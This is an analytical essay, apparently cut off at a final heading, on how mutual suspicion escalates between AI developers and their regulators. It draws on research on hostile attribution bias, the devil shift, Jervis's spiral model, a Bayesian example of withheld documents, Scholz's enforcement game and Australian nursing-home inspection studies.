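# Hostile attribution spirals between AI developers and the bodies that oversee them

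## How mutual suspicion can grow between a company and its overseers

In a hostile attribution spiral, two parties each interpret the other's ambiguous acts as attempts to harm or deceive, and the steps each takes to protect itself look to the other like further evidence of hostility. The idea draws on research into aggressive children, distrust inside organisations, policy conflicts and the origins of wars. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because a handful of companies build the most capable AI models while a growing number of overseers check their work. These overseers include regulators and other government agencies, outside organisations that test models or review safety claims, and the companies' own boards and safety teams.

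Suppose an agency asks a developer for the records of a safety test. The developer's lawyers worry that the records will turn up in a lawsuit, so they send a summary. Officials see the summary as concealment and issue a subpoena. Managers take the subpoena as proof that the agency has already decided to punish them, and route all further contact through the lawyers. The officials now learn less than before and have more reason to think the company is hiding things.

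All of this could have happened without anyone lying, but someone may have lied. If the missing records show that the model failed its test, the officials guessed right at the start. Suspicion is warranted when the evidence available at the time supports it, and an overseer without any warranted suspicion would be useless. But the summary, the subpoena and the silence look much the same whether or not someone lied, so it is hard to tell the two cases apart.

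### From one person's bias to an organisation's suspicion

Psychologists first described this problem in individuals. Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo coined the term "hostile attribution bias" in 1980 for a tendency to see hostile intent in ambiguous or benign behaviour. They showed photographs of people to aggressive boys aged 10 to 16, and some of the boys consistently saw hostility regardless of what the photographs showed. Kenneth Dodge and colleagues found a similar tendency in schoolchildren rejected by their classmates. In a typical test, a child watches a video of someone opening a door and knocking over another child's tower of toys, then says whether the person meant to be mean. Early results on the link between this bias and aggression were mixed, but more than a hundred later studies support it. The bias is associated much more with angry retaliation than with planned aggression.

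In Dodge's theory, a reaction is a series of steps: taking in cues, interpreting them, settling on a goal, thinking of possible responses, weighing them and acting. The bias is mainly in the interpretation, but it affects the other steps too. A child who expects hostility notices hostile cues first and thinks of fewer ways to respond. Children who have been abused at home or teased at school are more likely to develop this expectation, so it can start as a lesson from real experience that the child then applies too widely.

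Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, extended the question to organisations. He distinguished rational distrust, which grows out of a specific history of dealings with someone, from irrational distrust, which people hold in advance, without experiences that justify it. The sinister attribution error is a form of irrational distrust in which people ascribe personal and malevolent motives to acts that have other plausible causes. If a colleague passes in the corridor on Monday without saying hello, she may be angry about something that happened on Friday, or she may have got a traffic ticket on the way to work. When several explanations fit, an observer should logically hold each of them less firmly, but people who feel self-conscious or judged tend not to.

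To test this, Kramer gave 204 business students, half of them new to the school and half in their second year, eight short descriptions of a possible breach of trust by a fellow student. For each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the other student had deliberately acted against them and how likely it was that the cause was impersonal. New students rated the personal explanation 3.33 on average when the imagined offender was another newcomer and 3.92 when the offender was a second-year. Second-years' ratings were almost the same in both cases (3.43 and 3.45).

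The differences are modest and concern imagined slights. Overall, the students still thought the innocent explanation more likely, at 4.68 against 3.53. Kramer therefore measured a bias in judgement, well short of paranoia, and the data could not show whether self-consciousness caused the bias or followed from it. Later experiments support the general idea in other settings. *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007) reports four in which consumers reacted to flattery in a shop more negatively than the situation warranted. *Coping With Perceived Abusive Supervision* (Lopes, Kamau and Jaspal, 2018) is closer to oversight, and reports a survey of 90 British workers and an experiment with 100 more. Workers who experienced abusive supervision were more prone to read malice into innocent events, such as colleagues laughing nearby.

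Kramer suggested, as an extrapolation, that people in organisations who are "under intense evaluative scrutiny" might show the same pattern. If he was right, the pattern should apply first to staff at a company under inspection. They are in roughly the same position as the new students, unsure how they are judged and facing people with more standing. But officials answer to legislators, courts and newspapers, so they can feel watched too.

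Conversation is one way such a tilt could spread from individuals to an institution. The new students Kramer studied reported that their study groups spent much of their time discussing what had happened to them and how to interpret it. Companies and agencies do something similar in meetings after inspections and in memos to the file. If an official writes in a memo that a firm "stonewalled", the next official to open the file will see that conclusion but probably not the doubts that went with it.

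Applying findings about individuals to institutions is still the weakest step in the argument. An agency has no perceptions of its own, only those of its director, its inspectors, who disagree with one another, and its lawyers, whose job is to prepare for the worst. It can act as if it believed the worst even when nobody inside it does. Similarly, a company lawyer who refuses to release a document may simply be following professional habit. The reverse also happens, as when a rule that two people must approve a penalty restrains an angry inspector. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the same difficulty with governments in *War and Misperception* (1988). It is hard to establish what a statesman perceives, let alone a country, because a researcher has to separate the statesman's real beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds. Experiments on students and shoppers can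 suggest where to look, but evidence of what an institution believed has to come from its own conduct and papers.

### The devil shift

Political scientists have tried to measure misperception between organised opponents directly. *The Devil Shift* (Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin, 1987) proposed that people in policy conflicts see their opponents as stronger and more "evil" than they really are. The existing evidence was contradictory. In the American Civil War, General McClellan refused to attack because he was convinced that Lee had more troops, but most of the powers that went to war in 1914 seriously underestimated their enemies.

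The argument rests on two psychological claims. People remember defeats more vividly than victories, so the other side always seems to be winning. They also find it hard to think well of themselves and their opponents at the same time. Organisational incentives play a part too, because interest groups and parties that exaggerate the enemy find it easier to keep their members together. These incentives best explain how a whole institution might come to hold a distorted view. They also make the distortion harder to measure, since a spokesman who exaggerates for the benefit of members may not believe the exaggeration.

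Sabatier and his co-authors surveyed 200 people involved in land use and water quality policy at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where developers and conservationists had fought since the mid-1960s. The respondents wrongly doubted that their opponents had legitimate motives or behaved reasonably. The results on power were mixed.

In the largest test since then, *Dealing with bad guys*, Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2015) studied the nine most important Swiss policy processes of 2001 to 2006, including laws on nuclear energy, telecommunications and pensions. They held 212 face-to-face interviews with representatives of parties, interest groups, government bodies and other organisations, and sorted 142 of these organisations into opposing coalitions. They expected less of a devil shift than elsewhere because Switzerland has a reputation for consensus.

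To measure power, they compared the share of an organisation's opponents who called it very influential with the share of all interviewees who did. To measure "evil", which here means an exaggerated distance between beliefs, they compared the share of opponents who reported divergent views with a distance calculated from how satisfied each organisation was with the outcome on each issue. In the pension reform, for example, the Radical Democratic Party's calculated distance from the Left was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Left's perception of that distance averaged 0.89. The gap of 0.44 is the devil shift.

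The average gap in beliefs was significant in seven of the nine processes, at between 0.21 and 0.40. Opponents did not significantly overestimate each other's power in any of the nine, and they underestimated it in three. The evidence that opponents exaggerate each other's malice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they exaggerate each other's power.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because two features of the method probably inflate it. The same question was used to sort organisations into opposing coalitions and to measure perceived distance, so the "opponents" had largely named each other as divergent from the start. The method also compares a yes-or-no answer about divergence with a graded distance in satisfaction, which are different kinds of measure. Comparisons between kinds of organisation are safer, because the inflation affects all of them. Opponents misjudged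 the beliefs of parties and interest groups by about 0.1 more than those of state bodies, and they misjudged powerful organisations more than weak ones.

Fischer and colleagues measured how opponents see each organisation, and found that opponents misperceived state bodies less than they did parties. The study did not measure whether officials are less prone to demonise others, so that remains open. An agency that acts as a policy broker between coalitions is also in a different position from one that has just fined somebody.

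*Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* reports two studies of individual partisans in the debates over abortion and party politics. They overstated their disagreement with their adversaries, especially on the values central to their own side. *Mutual and Self Perceptions of Opposing Advocacy Coalitions* (Vogeler and Bandelow, 2018) examined the dispute over Stuttgart 21, a German infrastructure project, and found that the best predictor of how badly the two camps misread each other was how radical people's views on the project were.

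#### Does meeting the other side help?

A natural remedy would be to have the opponents meet. Sweden has done this for the management of bears, wolves, lynx, wolverines and golden eagles. Since 2009, each of its 21 regions has had a committee on which hunters, conservationists, farmers, politicians and others make decisions together. *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management* (Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt, 2020) reports surveys of the roughly 305 members in 2013 and 2017, with response rates of 62 and 71 per cent. The surveys asked which interests had the most power over carnivore policy.

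In the north in 2013, each coalition was more likely to name its opponent's interest as one of the most powerful than its own. Nature conservation was named by 86 per cent of the hunting coalition and nobody in the conservation coalition, while hunting was named by 89 per cent of the conservation coalition and 38 per cent of the hunting coalition. Nilsson and colleagues found no significant change four years later in how any of the six coalitions, two in each of three regions of the country, saw its opponent.

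This is a limited warning against putting too much faith in round tables. The survey covered power but not malice, where the evidence for the devil shift is strongest. It also had no independent measure of power, so it shows that the camps disagreed but not which of them was mistaken. The coalitions had only 6 to 38 members, so a real change could have gone undetected. In central Sweden, the share of the hunting coalition that named conservation fell from 74 to 52 per cent, and even that drop was not statistically significant. Four years may also be too short for a change to appear.

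The share of people in the hunting coalitions who named government agencies as a leading power rose from almost none in 2013 to between 71 and 88 per cent in 2017. Nilsson and colleagues point out that national authorities still set the goals and rules, and that committee members had found they had less influence than they expected. Lake Tahoe is a more hopeful case. Surveys there in 1984, 1990 and 2004 found fewer and fewer people who showed the devil shift, and Fischer and colleagues connect the decline partly with a management plan that the parties negotiated in 1987, after years of open conflict. The difference may be that the Tahoe parties settled something that mattered to them, while the Swedish committees controlled only part of the decision, but two cases are too few to establish this.

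### Threats, concessions and the other side's intentions

None of this research settles what an overseer should do about a company it has come to distrust. Jervis, writing about states, compared two models. In the spiral model, which he associates with the First World War, two states could settle their differences, but each sees the other as a threat to its vital interests. Each makes threats to protect itself, and these confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, which draws on the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates how firmly others will resist, and their offers of compromise reinforce this mistake because it sees them as signs of weakness. As a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare notes, governments in both models choose a policy expecting compliance and get the opposite.

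The same conduct can call for opposite responses, depending on the motive behind it. A developer might refuse to hand over its test records, and the agency cannot tell why from the refusal alone. If the managers fear leaks and lawsuits, a threat of fines gives them more to fear, and they will disclose even less. A credible promise of confidentiality might get the records the same week. If instead they are hiding a failed test so that they can release a model on schedule, the promise only gives them more time, whereas a large enough fine would outweigh what they gain by hiding the result.

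Jervis concluded that people who favor the spiral model and people who favor the deterrence model disagree mostly about the other side's intentions. Two officials can agree on how frightened firms and greedy firms behave, and still disagree about which kind of firm they are overseeing.

He did think that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that others know this too, so they don't see how threatening their precautions look. Threatening acts are also more dramatic than cooperative ones, which can go unnoticed. In regulation, people might likewise remember a company's one refusal but forget its five years of punctual filings.

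Jervis takes one example of the first mistake from Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence, who argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. People can defend strict regulation in a similar way, by saying that an honest firm loses only time on paperwork. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the precaution changes how the other side behaves.

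Rising hostility does not prove that a misunderstanding caused it. Jervis's counterexample is the United States and Japan in the 1930s. Threats and countermeasures mounted up to the oil embargo and Pearl Harbor. Misperceptions were common, but the escalation mostly revealed aims that the two countries could not reconcile. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare accordingly reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception, as distinct from those that arise from real competition for security. The stakes can also rise during a dispute, because a party that has committed its prestige finds it more painful to back down than at the start, even if it understands its opponent perfectly.

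Regulated firms differ from states. A company can appeal against a regulator, whereas great powers have no court above them, and a regulator can often compel evidence where a foreign ministry would have to guess. The harm from error also falls differently, since an overseer's misplaced trust may hurt people outside the dispute. Still, Jervis's advice applies. Where intentions are uncertain, he wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if they rested on the wrong assumption, which means combining firmness with reassurance. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had worked out how to do this. Scholars of regulation have looked for the same combination in enforcement that starts with persuasion and can escalate, and in tripartism, which lets a third party watch both sides.

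### Three withheld documents

The mistake at the centre of a spiral has an exact form in probability theory. Suppose an official gives a 20% probability to the statement "this firm deceives". The official thinks that a deceiving firm withholds a requested document 60% of the time and an honest firm 30% of the time, since honest firms also have trade secrets and cautious lawyers. Bayes' rule then fixes how far a refusal should move the official's belief:

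$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{withholds} \mid \text{deceiver})}{P(\text{withholds} \mid \text{honest})}$$

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The fraction is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, so each refusal doubles the odds. They rise to 2 to 4 (33%) after one refusal, 4 to 4 (50%) after two, and 8 to 4 (67%) after three. The official has gone from mild doubt to thinking deception twice as likely as honesty without making any arithmetic error.

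Now suppose that the regulator threatened the firm with prosecution before making any of these requests. Lawyers at honest firms respond to such threats by advising their clients to release only what the law requires, so honest firms also start to withhold 60% of the time, as often as deceptive ones. The fraction becomes 0.6 over 0.6, which is 1. The refusals then give no information about whether the firm is deceptive, and the belief should stay at 20% no matter how many times it refuses.

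If a weaker threat raises the honest firms' refusal rate only halfway, to 45%, three refusals should bring the official's suspicion to 37%.

| How often an honest firm withholds | At the start | After one refusal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no threat) | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 45% (mild threat) | 20% | 25% | 31% | 37% |
| 60% (severe threat) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

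An official who keeps using the top row after a severe threat is treating the firm's reaction to the regulator as independent evidence about the firm. Jervis describes essentially the same error in the Korean War. American leaders thought that China had no reason to fear their troops' advance towards the Yalu River, on its border. When China intervened, they concluded that only unremitting hostility towards the United States could explain it. In the terms of the example, they had assumed that a China that was frightened but not hostile would almost certainly not fight.

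The order of events also matters. If the firm refused once before the threat and twice after it, only the first refusal counts, at full weight, so the right figure is 33%. Multiplying is also valid only if each refusal was a separate decision. If the firm's counsel decided once to withhold everything of a certain kind, three refusals under that decision count as one piece of evidence.

The firm may still be deceiving the official, and a one-in-five chance of deception may justify an inspection if the possible harm is large enough. An official who wants to think well of a firm can also misuse this reasoning by assuming after every refusal that an honest firm would have refused too. The official would learn more from a request that honest and deceptive firms would accept at different rates, even under threat, than from further demands for documents. Suppose the regulator offers to let a neutral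 reviewer read the documents in confidence, and that 80% of honest firms would accept but only 20% of deceptive ones would. A refusal would then raise the official's estimate of the chance of deception from 20% to 50%, and an acceptance would lower it to about 6%.

Company managers can make the same mistake about the regulator. If they refuse a request and then receive a subpoena, the subpoena is weak evidence of malice, because a fair-minded agency would have sent one too.

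### Capture and adversarial regulation

Two older worries about regulators correspond roughly to Jervis's two models. People who fear regulatory capture expect overseers to concede too much to companies seeking their own gain, while critics of adversarial regulation expect overseers to threaten companies that would have cooperated.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as a good with supply and demand. An industry wants subsidies, barriers against new competitors and help keeping prices up, and the politicians who can provide these want votes and money. Each member of the public loses too little to organise against the arrangement. On this view, friendly relations between a regulator and a firm are a bad sign,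 and a regulator that accepts an industry's reassurances without checking them may already be serving that industry.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that observers diagnose capture too readily. They defined it as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, or as the result of that process. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry caused the shift. A lenient decision alone proves none of this, since the regulator may have been short of staff, mistaken or right.

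In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described American inspectors who enforced detailed rules to the letter, whether or not a violation posed any real danger. Legislators and agencies had written these rules with the worst firms in mind, then applied them to everyone. Managers who had meant to comply became resentful, shared less with inspectors, contested citations, and did the minimum the rules required. Kagan widened the argument in *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), his term for a style of governing in which lawyers and litigation dominate how policy is made and carried out and how disputes are settled. He considered this style costly, slow and unpredictable, but granted that it gives people without political influence a way to challenge powerful organisations, which is a large part of why its defenders value it. They can also argue that some firms do evade the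 rules, and that a regulator unwilling to sue has little bargaining power.

Both terms are also used as accusations, and either accusation can itself be a hostile attribution. Sabatier and his co-authors cite Paul Culhane's 1981 study of the US Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management, which manage much of America's public land. Environmentalists thought that economic users of the land had captured the agencies, while the economic users thought that environmentalists had. At least one side had to be wrong, so a complaint of capture is weak evidence of capture until somebody has examined the agency's decisions.

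### Four questions for a dispute

Four questions help distinguish a hostile attribution spiral from warranted suspicion. They apply to older disputes over nursing homes, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and to recent ones over AI: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, the fights over California's safety bills, the standing of outside evaluators, and the conflicts between OpenAI's leaders and its board and safety staff.

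1. Was the triggering act open to an innocent reading? A late report is, as a rule, and a forged one is not. The test is what the other party could have known at the time, including any reason that the actor gave.

2. Did the other side act on the worst reading before checking it? Checking can mean asking for an explanation, sending an inspector or consulting someone neutral. An emergency may leave no time for it, and then a temporary measure with a quick review says something different about the overseer than a permanent penalty does.

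3. Did the response give new grounds for suspicion? This is the question that the Bayesian example addresses. It requires a timeline, because a refusal before a threat and a refusal after it carry different weight.

4. Did later evidence bear the worst reading out? Here outcome and reasoning can come apart. Jervis recalls Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office, who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could in order to overturn the existing order. Vansittart was right, but Jervis could not tell whether he had better evidence or better reasoning than the officials who disagreed with him. Suspicion that proves correct may have been a lucky guess, and a careful judgement that deception was probable does not become careless because the firm turns out to be honest. An answer therefore has to record what the suspicious party knew when it acted as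 well as what came out afterwards. Sometimes nothing comes out, since intentions can stay uncertain even with every file open.

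## Australian nursing homes: what trusting, lenient and hostile inspection did

Between 1988 and 1990, researchers followed the results of Australian government inspections at 410 nursing homes. Most of the homes had a second inspection, so the researchers could see whether homes did better or worse after inspectors trusted them, went easy on them or treated them as wrongdoers. Few studies test so directly whether an overseer's hostility changes the behavior of those it oversees. The researchers drew their theory partly from psychology and partly from a simple game.

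### A game between a firm and an agency

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) asked when a regulator can safely be lenient with a firm that would save money by cheating. In his game, the firm either complies or evades, and the agency is either flexible or punitive. A flexible agency overlooks trivial violations and accepts cheaper ways of reaching the same goal. A punitive one enforces every rule to the letter and prosecutes. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

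Scholz illustrated the payoffs with two pollution-control cases he had investigated in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on changes to production that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another, a firm spent years fighting a similar rule through legal challenges, then installed the smallest scrubber it could and ran it at minimal efficiency. Scholz put rough figures on these two outcomes and added hypothetical ones for cases where one side takes advantage of the other. Each cell shows the yearly cut in pollution and the firm's yearly cost.

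| | Agency is flexible | Agency is punitive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm pays most when it complies and the agency is punitive, because it pays for its own clean-up programme and then has to buy the scrubber as well.

Suppose the firm and the agency meet only once. Evading saves the firm $1 million whether the agency is flexible or punitive, and punishing gains the agency 25 tons whether the firm complies or evades. So the firm evades, the agency punishes, and they end up with 75 tons at $3 million when they could have had 100 tons at $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side has good reason to expect the worst of the other, so their suspicion doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

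Even the California firm and agency that did cooperate were nervous about it. The firm had to develop its alternative without formal approval, and the agency had to consent without knowing whether the firm's estimates were accurate. The firm reported its progress in formal letters, but the agency would discuss it only unofficially, by phone.

If the two expect to keep meeting, the agency can play tit for tat. It starts out flexible and afterwards is punitive only towards firms that evaded in the previous round. Let *t* be the firm's payoff from evading a flexible agency, *r* from complying with a flexible one, *p* from evading a punitive one and *s* from complying with a punitive one. In the table these are −1, −2, −3 and −4. Let *w* be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the firm today. Scholz showed that the firm does best by complying whenever

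$$w > \max\left(\frac{t-r}{r-s},\ \frac{p-s}{t-p}\right)$$

Both fractions equal 0.5 here. In the table, evading saves $1 million this year, but the punishment adds $2 million to next year's costs, so evasion costs more than it saves for any firm that values next year's dollar at more than 50 cents. Scholz estimated that an average industrial corporation would value it at about 80 cents. A firm close to bankruptcy cares much less about next year and may evade whatever the agency threatens.

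### One misread act

In Scholz's basic model, the agency and the firm each know at the end of the year what the other did, but real regulators often don't. Suppose both play tit for tat, and in year 1 the agency mistakes the firm's compliance for evasion, perhaps because of a faulty monitor.

| Year | Firm | Agency | Pollution cut | Firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies, but looks evasive | Flexible | 100 tons | $2 million |
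| 2 | Complies | Punitive | 125 tons | $4 million |
| 3 | Evades | Flexible | 50 tons | $1 million |
| 4 | Complies | Punitive | 125 tons | $4 million |
| 5 | Evades | Flexible | 50 tons | $1 million |

The two keep taking turns retaliating as long as both follow the rule. From year 2 on they average 87.5 tons at $2.5 million, which is worse for both than if there had been no mistake. A second mistake can make this worse. If the agency also misreads the firm's compliance in year 2, it stays punitive in year 3, when the firm starts to evade, and from then on each side punishes the other every year.

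A firm that cared only about money would avoid a run of retaliation by absorbing the $4 million in year 2 and complying again in year 3, and the agency would be flexible from then on. The retaliation continues only if managers respond to punishment with evasion, for instance because they take it as a sign that the agency is out to get them. So in this game, a hostile attribution spiral requires both an error by the agency and resentment at the firm.

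The agency can end the cycle of retaliation by occasionally letting an apparent evasion go unpunished. Once it stays flexible instead of retaliating, both sides go back to cooperating. If it forgives one apparent evasion in three at random, the original mistake leads to an average of two punitive years instead of an endless series.

The agency can't forgive much more often than that. If the firm values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, a punishment that costs it $2 million next year is worth $1.6 million to it now. To outweigh the $1 million that evasion saves, the chance of punishment has to be above 1/1.6, or 62.5%, so the agency can overlook at most 37.5% of apparent evasions. Scholz pointed out that if the agency takes twice as long to find out what a firm has done, the future dollar is in effect worth 64 cents instead of 80. The agency can then overlook only about 22%. Conduct that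 is hard to observe is also easy to misread, so the agency has less room to forgive when it is more likely to be mistaken. An agency that asks for an explanation before it punishes can do better than one that forgives at random, provided that honest firms find it easier to explain themselves.

### The pyramid and the third party

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian regulation scholar John Braithwaite, built on Scholz's game. Its enforcement pyramid is a published series of responses that starts with persuasion and escalates to severe sanctions only if persuasion fails. In a typical version, the steps after persuasion are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, and finally suspension or revocation of the firm's licence. The regulator moves back down when the firm complies again. Most dealings stay at the bottom, but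 Ayres and Braithwaite thought they would do so only if firms believed the regulator would use the severe sanctions. A misreading also does less harm than in the two-choice game, because an agency can withdraw a mistaken letter more easily than a prosecution.

Ayres and Braithwaite saw that their own proposal could make it easier for firms to capture their regulators. Cooperation grows when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and officials have the discretion to reward good conduct, but capture depends on the same conditions. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating officials, limiting their discretion and giving one agency many industries to watch, therefore also make cooperation harder. Figures that Scholz took from Bardach and Kagan illustrate the trade-off. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration had one inspector for every 1,515 sites and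 a reputation for going by the book, while California's milk and dairy inspectorate had one for every 63 and a reputation for cooperation. An inspector with 63 dairies can get to know every owner, which makes it easier to tell an honest mistake from a fraud but harder to prosecute.

In Scholz's table, it might take little for an industry to capture the agency. Being punitive gains the agency 25 tons more than being flexible, whatever the firm does. If a friendly industry's political support in Congress were worth 26 tons to the agency, it would do best by always being flexible. The firm would notice and evade every year, and pollution would fall by only 50 tons. Scholz noted that groups that benefit from strict rules can also apply pressure, threatening an agency with lawsuits, bad publicity and accusations of favouritism until it is punitive towards everyone.

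Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism as an answer to regulatory capture. It gives a public-interest group access to the regulator's information, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same standing to sue or prosecute as the regulator. The firm then gains less from buying off the regulator, because the group can still take the firm to court.

A firm could try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role. An uncompromising group is a harder problem, because if it sues over every concession, the agency can no longer offer the flexibility that makes compliance worthwhile. The right to information and the right to sue also conflict, since a firm that fears litigation will tell the regulator less if a possible plaintiff is listening.

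### What happened in the homes

In 1987 the Australian federal government took over nursing home inspection from the states and replaced their rules with 31 standards for results, covering health care, privacy and dignity, freedom of choice, safety and other parts of residents' lives. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) describe the new inspections in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*. A team of at least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They rated every standard as met, in need of action or in need of urgent action, discussed the ratings with the staff and agreed on plans to fix any problems. If a home did not improve, the federal government could stop its funding for new residents, withhold the yearly increase for inflation or end its funding entirely. The states could still fine the owner $2,000 or withdraw the home's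 licence.

The government agreed to inspect a random sample of 242 homes around the country's four largest cities, and the researchers added another 168 that the government inspected in those areas in the same period. Their interviews with the directors of nursing, who ran the homes, often lasted as long as three hours. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first visit. The researchers counted how many of the 31 standards each home met at each visit and studied the change. Inspectors' ratings agreed closely, even though some standards were as broad as "dignity". When independent inspectors rated 50 of the homes again, the correlations between the two sets of scores were .93 to .96.

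The main test concerned Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming, which is disapproval that respects the person and ends in forgiveness. Stigmatising shaming does neither, and treats the offence as proof that the person is evil (Harris, 2006, *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*). The theory predicts that reintegrative shaming will reduce offending and that stigmatising shaming will increase it. A stigmatising inspector resembles someone with a hostile attribution bias, because both infer bad character directly from a bad result.

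Makkai and Braithwaite asked inspectors about their attitudes to enforcement and grouped the inspection teams by their answers. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), they reported that compliance improved significantly in homes visited by teams that disapproved of violations but believed in respect and forgiveness. It fell by about the same amount in homes visited by stigmatising teams, and homes visited by tolerant, understanding teams came in between. The benefit of respectful disapproval was larger where the home and the team depended on each other, and it disappeared where they did not. This fits Scholz's emphasis on continuing relationships, but it also means that the approach worked best in the conditions that most worry people who fear regulatory capture.

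Braithwaite and Makkai's *Trust and Compliance* (1994) found that compliance improved after encounters in which managers believed inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. It recommended that regulators try dialogue and trust first, and escalate to punishment when firms abuse that trust.

Praise had a similar effect. Inspectors reported how often they praised staff, for example by telling them that they had caring values or encouraging them when they did something well. In the 1996 analysis, a home inspected by a team one standard deviation above average on this scale would be expected to meet about 1.5 more of the 31 standards at its second inspection than its first result would otherwise predict. The director's belief that the inspectors had listened and that the director had some influence over the outcome also predicted improvement, but the general measure of perceived fairness that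 included this belief did not.

Resentment could plausibly explain the opposite effect. The head of an American state's nursing home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who thought a fine unfair would take the money out of food or medical supplies and blame the bureaucrats. At the next inspection, the officials would find residents eating worse and conclude they had been right about the owner.

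The studies compare hundreds of homes, so they answer the four questions only on average. A failed standard is usually ambiguous, because the cause can be too few nurses, bad management or an owner skimming money. The stigmatising teams leaned towards a harsh interpretation, but a survey of attitudes can't establish whether they checked it in each home. The drop in compliance after their visits would have given them new grounds for suspicion, and this is the part of a spiral that the studies support best. It remains unknown whether the harsh interpretation was right, because the ratings measured residents' care and not the owners' motives.

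### Where the inspectors came from and where they hoped to go

If friendly inspection works, an inspector's friendliness is weak evidence of capture. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) reports that capture among Australian nursing home inspectors took three forms that did not reliably go together: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and simply not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Those who hoped for a job in the industry tended to identify and sympathise with it, but past employment there made no difference to either attitude.

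But neither the attitudes nor the career ties explained much about how toughly inspectors enforced the standards. An inspector could sympathise with managers and still fail their homes. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation, and that banning moves between the industry and the agency is a flawed policy. Zheng's *The revolving door* reviews later research that mostly supports their doubts. Some studies find no conclusive effect of career moves on enforcement, and others find that officials who want industry jobs are more aggressive, possibly to show their expertise to future employers.

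They also found that, over time, tougher inspectors were more likely than softer ones to leave the agency. An agency can therefore grow lenient without anyone changing their mind, and a study of individual inspectors' careers alone could miss this.

### How much the homes can prove

The most serious doubt is whether distrust caused compliance to fall. The government did not assign homes to respectful or hostile inspectors at random, and Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, acknowledge that they could not run randomised trials. *Trust and Compliance* itself reports that inspectors were more distrustful towards homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care. If inspectors were right to suspect that these homes were about to get worse, compliance would have fallen after their visits even if their distrust did no harm.

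This objection is stronger against the finding on trust than against the one on shaming. A manager's sense of being trusted comes from one encounter, and the state of the home can affect it. The shaming study used the inspectors' general attitudes, which a single home is unlikely to have shaped. But inspectors may have flattered themselves when describing their approach to researchers, and even those who believe in respect can sometimes be curt. Inspectors also produced the compliance scores, so respectful teams might have been more generous at the second visit, although the close agreement between independent raters makes a large bias unlikely. Braithwaite was also testing his own theory, which makes results from other settings more valuable.

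Tests of reintegrative shaming theory have had mixed results. Harris called the nursing-home study probably the strongest support for the theory up to 2006. In a survey of 1,400 Australian schoolchildren and their parents, children were more likely to bully others if their parents were stigmatising and less likely if they were not. A telephone survey of adults linked stigma to a greater expectation of committing offences but found no benefit from reintegrative shaming. Harris also interviewed 720 drink-drivers in Canberra whom researchers had randomly assigned to court or to a conference with people affected by the offence. The drivers found the conferences more reintegrative than court but no less stigmatising. *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (Harris 2007) later reported findings broadly in line with the theory among 652 tax offenders. Overall, the evidence that stigma does harm is somewhat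 stronger than the evidence that respectful disapproval does good.

Nursing homes also differ greatly from large companies. The director of a home hears the inspector's disapproval in person and can change the staff's routines the next day. In large companies, including AI developers, the people who meet the regulator may be lawyers with no say over the product. Relations between directors and inspectors in the Australian homes were also unusually good. Directors accepted an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings, and 84 per cent agreed that inspectors had shown no bias against them. Makkai and Braithwaite warned against generalising to industries with more conflict.

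During fieldwork in the United States, Braithwaite and his co-authors saw how one owner's legal defence can weaken later enforcement elsewhere. They accompanied inspectors to a home in a large city where, according to a paramedic, two nurses had stood waiting for an ambulance while a man died of cardiac arrest. They found rodent droppings, a live rat and a month without medication records. An earlier round of enforcement had forced the home to set goals for its residents, and the staff had chosen trivial ones, such as keeping food out of a purse three days a week. The inspectors thought that the authorities should probably close the home, but they responded weakly because a lawyer for another facility had recently given them a grilling that they did not want to repeat. An observer who knew only the outcome might have attributed it to capture, or even trust, rather than to this reluctance.

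### When punishment works

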